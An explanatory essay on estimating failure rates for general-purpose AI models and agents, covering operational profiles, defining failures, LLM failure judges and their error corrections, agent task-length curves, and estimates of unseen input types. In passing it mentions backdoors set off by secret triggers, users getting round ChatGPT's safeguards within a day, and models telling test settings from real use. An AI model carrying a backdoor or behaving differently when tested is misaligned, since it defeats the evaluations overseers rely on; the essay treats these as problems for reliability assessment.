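# Estimating failure rates for general-purpose AI under open-ended inputs, changing use and adversaries

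## What a failure-rate estimate assumes

A failure-rate estimate is a prediction of how often a system will fail in future use, based on how it behaved in tests. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices can use such estimates as part of their evidence for the strict safety certification they must pass. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, accept almost any request, and people use them for many tasks the developer never listed in advance. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate failure rates for these models well enough to matter.

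A phone company might use a model to answer customers' questions about their bills, while another firm offers the same model to the public as an open chat assistant. Although the model is identical, almost everything about estimating its failures differs between the two uses.

In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a United States Senate forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked that AI developers show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. He did not put a number on "safe" there, and reporters have recorded the numbers from his later talks and interviews differently. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below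 one in 10 million per year, that some engineers at AI companies put the risk of catastrophe from their own work at 60 or 70 per cent, and that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he accepts a risk of one in 10 million per year for a meltdown and asks for one in 100 million to one in a billion for human extinction, which in his view makes present systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Koch reports the meltdown figure as one in a million in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*.

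Russell's multipliers are imprecise. Seventy per cent divided by one in ten million is 7 million, which is in neither of his ranges. More seriously, the 70 per cent is somebody's opinion, with no time period attached, and he compares it with a yearly rate that engineers have to justify. Still, the argument doesn't depend on precise figures, because even if the insiders' guesses are a thousand times too high, the risk is thousands of times larger than the one he would accept.

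Russell also claims that testing can't close this gap. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this claim most fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but Russell is one of the seventeen authors, so the paper isn't independent support. They want developers to bear the burden of proof once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, and they argue that experiments alone can't meet it. Testers can miss a serious failure. The paper notes that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Somebody could also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and made it cryptographically hard to find. And every inference from tests assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones that arrive later.

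The proposed alternative combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. This moves the assumptions into the world model, because the guarantee holds only relative to that model. By the proposal's own definition, the model has to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. For an open chat assistant, that is at least as demanding as any assumption a tester makes.

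In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell said AI companies reply that no rule should require a high-confidence statement about safety, because they could not comply. He agreed that they couldn't, but blamed the kind of technology they chose. He compared them to an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds and then complained that regulators wanted proof the birds wouldn't eat the passengers. He later told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that slowing development down is the wrong remedy, and that developers should be allowed to proceed only if they demonstrate the necessary safety properties.

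In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) thinks the ordinary tools of software reliability still apply to language models, provided that the assessor asks how often particular users, under stated conditions, will meet a particular failure, rather than how good the model is in general. Whether that estimate is enough depends on what goes into it.

### From demands to a probability

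A demand is one unit of use on which the system can succeed or fail. The assessor has to choose what counts as one, such as a message, a conversation or a whole task. Zhao, who also uses a billing assistant as his example, treats one conversation about a billing dispute as a demand. The conversation ends when the customer gets an answer or gives up, when the assistant refers the case to a person, or when the exchange reaches a fixed limit. The system fails on a demand when the outcome does not meet the stated requirement. The operational profile lists the demands a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on the next demand from that profile.

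For a system that always gives the same response to the same demand, the formula is a weighted sum:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is demand $x$'s share of use, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the phone company's customers ask only three things.

| Question | Share among private customers | Share among business customers | $F(x)$ |
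|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my bill higher this month? | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| When is my payment due? | 28% | 30% | 0 |
| What do I get back if I cancel mid-month? | 2% | 20% | 1 |

For private customers the sum is 0.70 × 0 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. For business customers it is 0.20. Both groups use the same model, but business customers meet its single fault ten times as often. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability user-specific. The first problem in applying this calculation to the open chat assistant is that nobody can write down the left-hand column.

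When a system is used heavily, keeping the risk per year low requires a far lower failure probability per demand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. At one message each per week, that is about 36 billion messages a year. If any single message could set off some disaster, and society wanted the yearly chance of that disaster below one in ten million, the chance per message would have to stay below about three in a billion billion. Probably no disaster works quite like this, with every message carrying an equal and independent chance of causing it. But the calculation gives the scale of what Russell is asking for, which is far below any failure rate that anyone can establish by counting failures in tests.

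Russell is also asking about something other than reliability. In Zhao's usage, reliability is about delivering the required service under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. A billing assistant that refuses every third question is unreliable but quite safe. One that occasionally reveals a stranger's account details may have a very low failure probability and still be unacceptable. If a fraudster can trigger that disclosure at will, this is a security problem, and the average failure rate over ordinary customers has little bearing on it. Bengio and colleagues similarly class reliability problems as malfunctions, alongside loss of control, and treat malicious use separately. An assessor can produce evidence for a safety argument by defining "failure" as harm, but as Zhao says, a low average failure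 rate does not by itself establish safety or security.

### Where the chance comes from

It is natural to describe hardware failures with probabilities, because parts corrode and wear out, and small physical differences make two valves from the same batch last for different lengths of time. Software doesn't wear out. If a frozen deterministic program (one that nobody changes and that involves no randomness) contains a design fault, then given the same internal state, it fails every time on the inputs that trigger the fault and works every time on the others. Its failure-rate estimate is probabilistic because the assessor doesn't know which inputs trigger the fault or which inputs will arrive.

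A language model adds another source of randomness. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A customer can therefore ask the same question twice, with nothing changed in between, and get one right answer and one wrong one. So the 0 or 1 in the formula becomes the chance of failure on that demand over many runs. Suppose the model fails 1 per cent of the time on the question about a higher bill, never on the due date, and half the time on cancellations. For private customers the sum becomes 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.017. About two fifths of that comes from the most common question, even though a tester who tried it once would almost certainly have seen a correct answer.

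The model's weights and settings fix those fractions, so every copy has the same weak spot, unlike hardware that fails at random. Duplication therefore adds less safety than it would if the copies failed independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in $n$ times, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ times. Suppose two copies of the billing model answer each question separately, and a failure counts only when both are wrong. Independence would give a failure rate of 0.017², or about 0.0003. The real figure is 0.70 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5², or about 0.005, which is more than seventeen times worse, because cancellation questions are hard for both copies. Two quite different models might do better, but we would need to measure how much.

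The table also leaves out variation within each row. A calculator that ignores spaces returns the same result for "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model may have different chances of failure on two wordings of the same cancellation question. Zhao therefore wants assessors to model how often each wording occurs within a demand, as well as how often each demand occurs, unless the sampling of tests already accounts for this. Earlier turns of a conversation also matter because they become part of the input to later turns.

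This is why a count of known faults is weak evidence of a failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running, on average. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The tests that find faults best are deliberately unusual, as in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Their results are useful for repairs, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how often customers will run into the same problems without knowing how likely each test was to be chosen and reweighting the results to match real use.

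### What has to hold

In the simplest case, the assessor draws demands from the profile, runs them, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Because chance affects any sample, the assessor also reports an upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a company will accept the billing assistant only if the 95 per cent bound on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. The tests give an estimated rate of 1.8 per cent and a bound of 2.9 per cent, so the company does not accept the assistant, even though the true rate may well be low enough.

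That simple calculation depends on six things.

1. The assessor knows the operational profile. The phone company can at least look at its records of past billing questions. The provider of the open assistant has records too, but they cover only what people have thought of asking so far.
2. The tests come from that profile. A set of difficult exam questions doesn't, however useful it is for comparing models. Bengio and colleagues add an odder complication: it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so behaviour under test may not carry over even when the questions are well chosen.
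3. Outcomes are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another in the sample more or less likely.
4. The system stays fixed. For the billing assistant this includes the instructions the company gives the model, the policy documents it consults and any filters on its answers, as well as the model.
5. The failure judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an outcome was a failure) decides correctly.
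6. Nobody selects inputs in order to cause failure.

Reliability theory does not need all six conditions to hold, so people are wrong to call it useless for general-purpose AI on the grounds that such AI violates all of them. Reliability engineers have worked for decades on systems that violated one or another of these conditions, and Zhao lists methods for uncertain profiles, for correlated tests and for carrying evidence from one version to the next. It is unclear how far those methods extend to general-purpose AI.

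An assessor can still give a usable answer when the profile is uncertain. If the phone company knows only that cancellations make up between 2 and 20 per cent of questions, the failure probability in the table above lies between 0.02 and 0.20, and a cautious assessor reports 0.20. The assessor can also correct for dependence, but this leaves fewer observations. If 2,000 replies come from 200 conversations, and the replies within each conversation all succeed or fail together, the assessor should calculate with 200 observations. Some of the evidence from an old version can count towards a new one if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, though this is hard to show when a developer has retrained the whole model. For errors by the failure judge, experts can audit a sample of the verdicts and the assessor can allow for the mistakes they find, but the audit won't reveal a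 bias that the experts share.

The last condition differs from the others because it concerns an attacker who watches how the system responds and adjusts to it. Such an attacker does not draw inputs from any fixed profile, so there is no average failure rate to estimate. Zhao leaves this case to adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. He also says that nobody has yet validated his combined framework as a whole, and his billing example contains no real data.

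The methods can still be applied to the open chat assistant, but they become less and less informative. Suppose that 70 per cent of its use falls into kinds of demand that the assessor has tested, with a failure rate of 2 per cent, and the other 30 per cent falls into kinds that nobody has tested. The tested part contributes 1.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The untested part could contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, and reweighting the existing results cannot narrow that range because they include no observations of the untested kinds. So the assessor can defend a range from 1.4 to 31.4 per cent, and more tests of the familiar kinds will hardly change it.

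## Deciding what counts as a failure

In Zhao's example, the phone company's rule limits only failures of "severity 3 or higher", so the company has to decide which failures those are. Zhao suggests including materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that a problem is resolved when it isn't, but not an awkward sentence. The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, answers questions, and can recommend passing a case to staff, but it can't change the account. If it could issue refunds, the list would have to include more kinds of failure.

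The company must also decide how to score conversations that end without an answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations the assistant resolves 882, gives seriously wrong answers in 18, and refers 100 to staff. If a referral is an acceptable outcome, the failure rate is 1.8 per cent. If the company bought the assistant to replace those staff and counts every referral as a failure, the rate is 11.8 per cent. If it leaves referrals out of the count, the rate is 18 in 900, or 2 per cent. The company can lower the 1.8 per cent figure by making the assistant refer more cases.

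Training can also have the opposite effect. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that covered three families of language models. Models adapted to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. The people checking the answers overlooked some of the errors. A tester who counted only correct answers would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase in plausible wrong answers.

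No single requirement covers every use of the open chat assistant. A parent who asks for a bedtime story wants invented facts, but a patient who asks about a dose doesn't. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a programmer whose automated pipeline calls a model wants the same output every time, while someone brainstorming wants variety. They add that a model which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if someone checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

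The provider of the open assistant can still make claims about individual uses, such as how often the assistant gives a wrong dose when people ask about dosage. It can also make claims about outcomes that are failures in any use, such as showing one user's conversation to another, but these are a small part of what users would call failures. An overall "failure rate of the assistant" has no definite meaning until somebody decides what each user was entitled to expect.

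### Messages, conversations and tasks

If a conversation contains ten replies, and each fails independently with the same probability, a limit of 2.5 per cent per conversation requires that probability to stay below about 0.25 per cent. Replies in one conversation are rarely independent, so the real conversion is more complicated. The same limit looks alarming when expressed per hour, because a company that handles 400 billing conversations an hour could have ten serious failures every hour and still meet it. A reported rate of "0.25 per cent" is of little use to the company unless the assessor says it is a share of replies.

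The unit matters even more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard: at every point in the task, the agent's chance of failing in the next minute is the same. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive isotope decays. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length $h$, its success rate at length $t$ is

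$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = h \times \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about $0.32h$. So an agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks should complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 5.2 hours.

The main public figures for such lengths come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, METR gives the 50 per cent length only as "at least 16 hours", because its tasks can't support reliable measurements beyond that. With a constant hazard, the 80 per cent length would then be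 at least about 5.2 hours. METR reports 3 hours 6 minutes, which a constant hazard would match only if the 50 per cent length were about 9.6 hours.

This is some evidence against a constant hazard, but METR gets both lengths from a single logistic curve, fitted to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks, by finding where it crosses 50 and 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on the results at other lengths, as well as on how the agent did on three-hour tasks. The human times are also partly estimates. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50 per cent lengths of recent models by up to 20 per cent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims that the 80 per cent lengths are off by an order of magnitude.

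The gap can appear even if an agent doesn't become more dependable as it works, because tasks of similar length can differ in how hard they are for the agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks need a skill the agent lacks, and some long ones need only skills it has. Mixing these tasks flattens the curve of success against task length, so success is below the constant-hazard prediction on short tasks and above it on long ones, even if the hazard within each task never changes.

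The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his own earlier suggestion that the hazard is constant. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard to rise or fall:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k = 1$ and falls over time when $k$ is below 1. Every model Hamilton fitted had a $k$ significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6. With a 50 per cent length of 16 hours, a $k$ of 0.6 predicts an 80 per cent length of about 2.4 hours. The 80 per cent length reported for Mythos Preview lies between this and the prediction for $k = 1$. It would fit a $k$ of 0.6 if the true 50 per cent length were about 20 hours, but METR's tasks are too short to confirm that.

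The choice of curve matters far more at the reliability a business would want. Suppose the phone company applied its 2.5 per cent limit to an agent with a 50 per cent length of 16 hours. With a constant hazard, the agent would meet the limit on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With a $k$ of 0.6, it would meet the limit only on tasks of up to about 4 minutes. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the length an agent completes 99 per cent of the time differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent length. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects lengths at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the ones it measures, but a company deciding what to hand over to an agent today needs to know the length itself.

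### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and fails the rest. The other has a 60 per cent chance of completing any task. A company can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but it can't do that with the second. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose twelve measures in addition to accuracy.

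| Aspect | What the measures record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines both |
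| Safety | How often the agent breaks a stated rule, and how serious the breaches are |

To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share of successes $\hat{p}$, and average $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over all tasks. The agent that always completes the same tasks scores 1. The agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each task would score 0.04 over very many runs. The experiments used only five runs per task, at which chance alone would raise that score to about 0.23 on average, so low scores in these experiments somewhat overstate consistency.

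The safety score is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The paper keeps this score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still get a high average. But the safety score has the same weakness, since an agent scores 0.99 whether it commits one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks or four low-severity ones. Zhao's rule avoids this by setting a limit on serious failures alone.

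Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Across these releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved, even with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.

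The newest models did break rules markedly less often, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, although on GAIA it was still a poor guide to which attempts had succeeded. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake the phone company worries about.

These results are good evidence that accuracy can rise without other problems improving. They aren't failure rates for anyone's use, because the tasks come from two benchmarks rather than an operational profile, and the same models might have scored differently with different tools. The consistency measure also doesn't show which tasks fail, and an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score of 1.

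### When the failure judge is wrong

The customer-service benchmark had 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. On the corrected set, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. Their confidence also looked better calibrated, because they were no longer counted as overconfident for being sure of a right answer.

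Most assessors can't afford to have people read every conversation, so they use another language model as the failure judge. Such judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own, and they make two kinds of error: they miss failures and they flag good outcomes. When failures are rare, wrong flags can outnumber the real failures many times over. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good outcomes. In a million conversations we would expect roughly this:

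| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outcomes | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The judge reports 1,090 failures, or about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the true rate. If the developer removed every fault, the reported rate would fall only to 10 in 10,000. Yet the same judge would work well for the phone company, because at a true rate of 1.8 per cent it would report about 1.7 per cent.

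If the assessor knows the judge's error rates, correcting the count is simple. Let $q$ be the share of conversations the judge flags, $s$ the share of real failures it catches, and $f$ the share of good outcomes it wrongly flags. Then $q = ps + (1-p)f$, and solving for the failure probability $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, this correction gives exactly 1 in 10,000. But the assessor has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample that people have labelled, and when failures are rare, a small error in $f$ changes the result a lot. If the assessor believes the judge flags 0.10 per cent of good outcomes and it really flags 0.11 per cent, the corrected estimate is 2.1 in 10,000. If it really flags 0.09 per cent, the estimate is below zero. To estimate $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need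 people to label about 380,000 good outcomes. In the process they would find about 38 real failures, and could estimate the failure rate from those without the judge.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the share of the large unlabelled set that the judge marks as failures and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample, without modelling the judge's errors. If the judge marks 5 per cent of the unlabelled conversations as failures, and its rate on the labelled ones is 1.4 points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 3.6 per cent. This avoids bias in large samples, but the correction is only as precise as the labelled sample allows.

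How much the judge can add follows from a formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. In large samples, when the assessor has to estimate the judge's error rates from the labelled conversations, even unlimited judge verdicts reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the fraction

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(s-f)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

which is the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts. For the judge above and a true rate of 1.8 per cent, it is about 0.85, so the verdicts can be worth as much as having 6.5 times as many human labels. At 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.07, and a limitless supply of verdicts is worth only 8 per cent more human labels. A refined version of prediction-powered inference has the same limit.

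Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood to get better estimates from small labelled samples. From the labelled conversations they calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the values of $p$, $s$ and $f$ that best explain all the verdicts while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This rules out implausible error rates when labels are scarce. They tested the method on a small model that classifies toxic comments and on an older chat model that sometimes gives unsafe replies, and it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent. A version that first groups conversations by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30 per cent. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having up to about 10 and 40 per cent more labels. That saves money, but not enough to make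 it practical to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The paper also proves that if the assessor fixes the judge's error rates at the wrong values, the resulting bias remains however much data is collected. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an error in $f$ biases the estimate about 10,000 times as much as an error of the same size in $s$. An earlier version of the work, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, presented at ICLR 2026 workshops, took its ranges from known bounds on the judge's performance instead. Such bounds could add information that the labelled sample lacks, provided they hold for this judge on this task.

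These corrections all assume that the judge's error rate is the same on labelled and unlabelled conversations. A judge that is accurate in English may be much worse in another language, so Zhao asks how much audited evidence each important group of demands needs. Several judges can share a bias, just as several experts can, and someone attacking the assistant may also mislead its judge.

For very rare failures, the phone company would do better to choose those that a simple program can recognise. A program can detect another customer's account number in a reply by checking the reply against the company's records, and it should raise almost no false alarms. Nobody can write such a program for "materially wrong advice", so the company has to rely on people's labels for that and settle for a limit of a few per cent on the failure rate.

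## Describing the inputs a model will meet

After deciding what counts as a failure, the phone company needs an operational profile, which gives each type of demand's share of use. It first sorts demands into types that may differ in difficulty. Zhao suggests sorting billing conversations by what the customer wants, the language, the customer's circumstances and the documents available to the assistant. The company then counts how often each type occurs in its records. If it has no records, it can survey customers or ask its staff, though few of them will remember the rare requests.

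Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recorded conversations with private customers, or 2 per cent, are about cancelling mid-month. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. The company has records of only 40 conversations with business customers, and 8 of those, or 20 per cent, are about cancelling. With so few records, the interval is wider, from 9 to 36 per cent. If the assistant fails on half of all cancellation questions, these questions add between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points to the failure probability for private customers, and between 4.5 and 18 points for business customers. The company should carry these ranges through to its final estimate. It can narrow them by partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards those of similar groups, but the result will be misleading if the groups aren't similar.

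More records won't correct a bias in how the company collected them. If the records come from calls to human staff, they may not show what people will ask a machine. Ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. Zhao therefore wants assessors to date each profile, list its gaps, and judge it by how well it helps predict failures in later use.

### Sorting free text

Customers can phrase a billing question in countless ways, and a long conversation is almost certain to differ from every earlier one. An assessor therefore has to count types of input, and has to choose those types because the data don't determine them. Broad types group easy inputs with hard ones, but narrowing them leaves too few examples in each for a useful count.

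Suppose the company treats refunds as one type. The assistant fails on 2 per cent of simple refund questions, but on 40 per cent of those about a phone the customer is paying for in instalments. Instalment cases make up 30 per cent of real refund questions, so the true failure rate for the type is 13.4 per cent. If instalment cases make up only 10 per cent of the refund tests, the measured rate will be 5.8 per cent, less than half the true rate, even if the profile gives the right share for refunds.

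This problem disappears if the company uses real conversations as a ready-made profile and draws its tests from them at random, because each type then contains the right mix. The choice of types matters most when somebody writes the tests or takes them from a benchmark.

### From task groups to a range of reliabilities

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) proposes HIP-LLM, a method for combining results from different groups of tasks. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure, when those tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile.

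The assessor sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, divides each domain into subdomains, and counts successes in each subdomain. HIP-LLM assumes that success rates within a domain cluster around a common average, so good results in one kind of coding raise the estimate for another. It treats the domains as independent, on the grounds that failures at coding are weak evidence about failures at law.

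The method also uses the assessor's belief from before testing, which the assessor can state as a range. As a simpler example, suppose the billing assistant succeeds in 45 of 50 test conversations in Spanish. The assessor gives the prior belief the same weight as 20 more conversations, of which 80 to 95 per cent, or 16 to 19, succeed. Adding these to the test results gives an estimate between 61/70 and 64/70, or 87 to 91 per cent. With 4,500 successes in 5,000 tests, the same range of prior beliefs would give estimates that all round to 90.0 per cent.

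Finally, the assessor weights the success rates by use, first within each domain and then across domains. The weights can be fixed numbers or uncertain quantities. HIP-LLM calculates a probability curve over the possible reliability values for each prior belief in the permitted range, and reports the lowest and highest curves.

The weights can matter more than everything else. The paper's experiments included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9 per cent on BoolQ and 55.2 per cent on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. Two different mixes of these questions give the following success rates.

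| Share of BoolQ / RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 20% / 80% | 62.3% | 85.2% |

The relative difference grows over a longer run of tasks. GPT-4o would answer ten questions in a row correctly about 17 per cent of the time with the first mix and about 1 per cent with the second. An assessor who knows only that the true mix lies between these two has to report an accuracy range of 62.3 to 83.8 per cent, and further testing on either set of questions won't narrow it much.

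This arithmetic is sound, but the paper's numbers are less so. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they set the weights from the sizes of the benchmark datasets. With those weights, their listed scores would make GPT-4o the least reliable of their four models, at about 68 per cent. Yet in their final curves it ranks second, and all four models fall between about 80 and 87 per cent, so the 55.2 may also be a mistake. They also tested the method on simulated data where they knew the true reliability. With large samples, its estimates were closer to the truth when it used weights that ignored actual use than when it used the true weights. Some of the reported medians lie outside their own 90 per cent intervals. HIP-LLM is a reasonable way to organise an assessment, but these experiments don't show that it is more accurate than simpler methods. The method also assumes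 that every task starts in a fresh chat session, which rules out agents and any use where one task affects the next.

### One demand in many wordings

In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer who wants to leave may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". The demand is the same, but the assistant may handle one wording better than the other. Suppose 60 per cent of customers who ask about cancelling mid-month ask a plain question, and the assistant fails on 30 per cent of these. The other 40 per cent bury the question in a complaint, and it fails on 80 per cent of those. The failure rate for the demand is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, or 50 per cent, but a tester who writes only plain questions will report 30 per cent.

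Older models could be extremely sensitive to prompt formatting. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, and varying only the formatting changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. We can't tell from this maximum how often users would have met a bad format.

Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness in much newer models. They divide an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and count any ratio above 1 as 1. This measure can miss changes that cancel out. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks in the original wording and 60 after rewording gets a perfect score, even if rewording turned 40 successes into failures and 40 failures into successes.

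Other researchers look at the worst wording of each request. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that even strong open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did substantially worse on their worst-case prompts, and that it was often hard to predict which prompts those would be. Worst-case accuracy can be very low even when average accuracy is high. If a model fails on a different tenth of the tasks with each of ten wordings, its average failure rate is 10 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because it fails on every task with one of the wordings. The worst case is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying, but ordinary customers experience an average, weighted by how often they use each wording.

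To find those weights, the phone company can look at how customers have phrased and rephrased their requests, or describe a situation to a sample of people and ask them to write the message they would send. A language model can produce thousands of paraphrases with little effort, but some will change the meaning of the question and others will be sentences no customer would write. If the company knows the weights only roughly, it can report a range for the demand's failure rate, as it does when it is unsure how common the demand is.

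### Estimating what the sample has missed

However carefully the company sorts its records, they will lack some types of demand. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate of how often such types will turn up. If a sample of $N$ inputs contains $n_1$ types that occur exactly once, then

$$\text{share of future inputs that belong to unseen types} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

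To see why, suppose we remove one input from the sample at random and treat it as new. Its type is missing from the rest of the sample only if that type occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such an input is $n_1/N$. If all inputs are independent draws from an unchanging profile, the next real input has almost the same chance of being a type not yet in the sample.

The answer depends heavily on how the assessor sorts the inputs. With invented figures for 10,000 billing conversations, it might look like this.

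| How the company sorts conversations | Types seen once | Estimated share of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| By what the customer wants | 12 | 0.12% |
| By what the customer wants, language and tariff | 900 | 9% |
| By the exact text of the first message | 9,700 | 97% |

All three estimates can be right. If the assistant failed on every conversation of an unseen type, they would add at most about 0.12 percentage points to the failure probability under the first sorting. Under the second, they could add 9 points, far more than the company's limit of 2.5 per cent. But the first sorting doesn't make the assistant safer. It puts many of the unusual conversations into familiar types, where the Good–Turing estimate doesn't count them. The estimate is most useful when the assistant does about equally well on everything within a type, which the company has to check separately.

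The estimate is also of little use for very rare demands. If no type in 10,000 conversations occurs exactly once, the formula gives an implausible estimate of zero. The difficulty is greater for the open chat assistant, because any sorting fine enough to separate easy requests from hard ones will probably leave a large share unseen.

### When the surprises never run out

A good model handles many types of input it has never met, so an unseen type may cause no trouble. The safety researcher Philip Koopman is concerned with the surprises that a system handles badly. In slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, he imagined two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles (Koopman, 2018). In his example, developers test both cars for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

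| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| What the test shows | Every kind, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, if the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |

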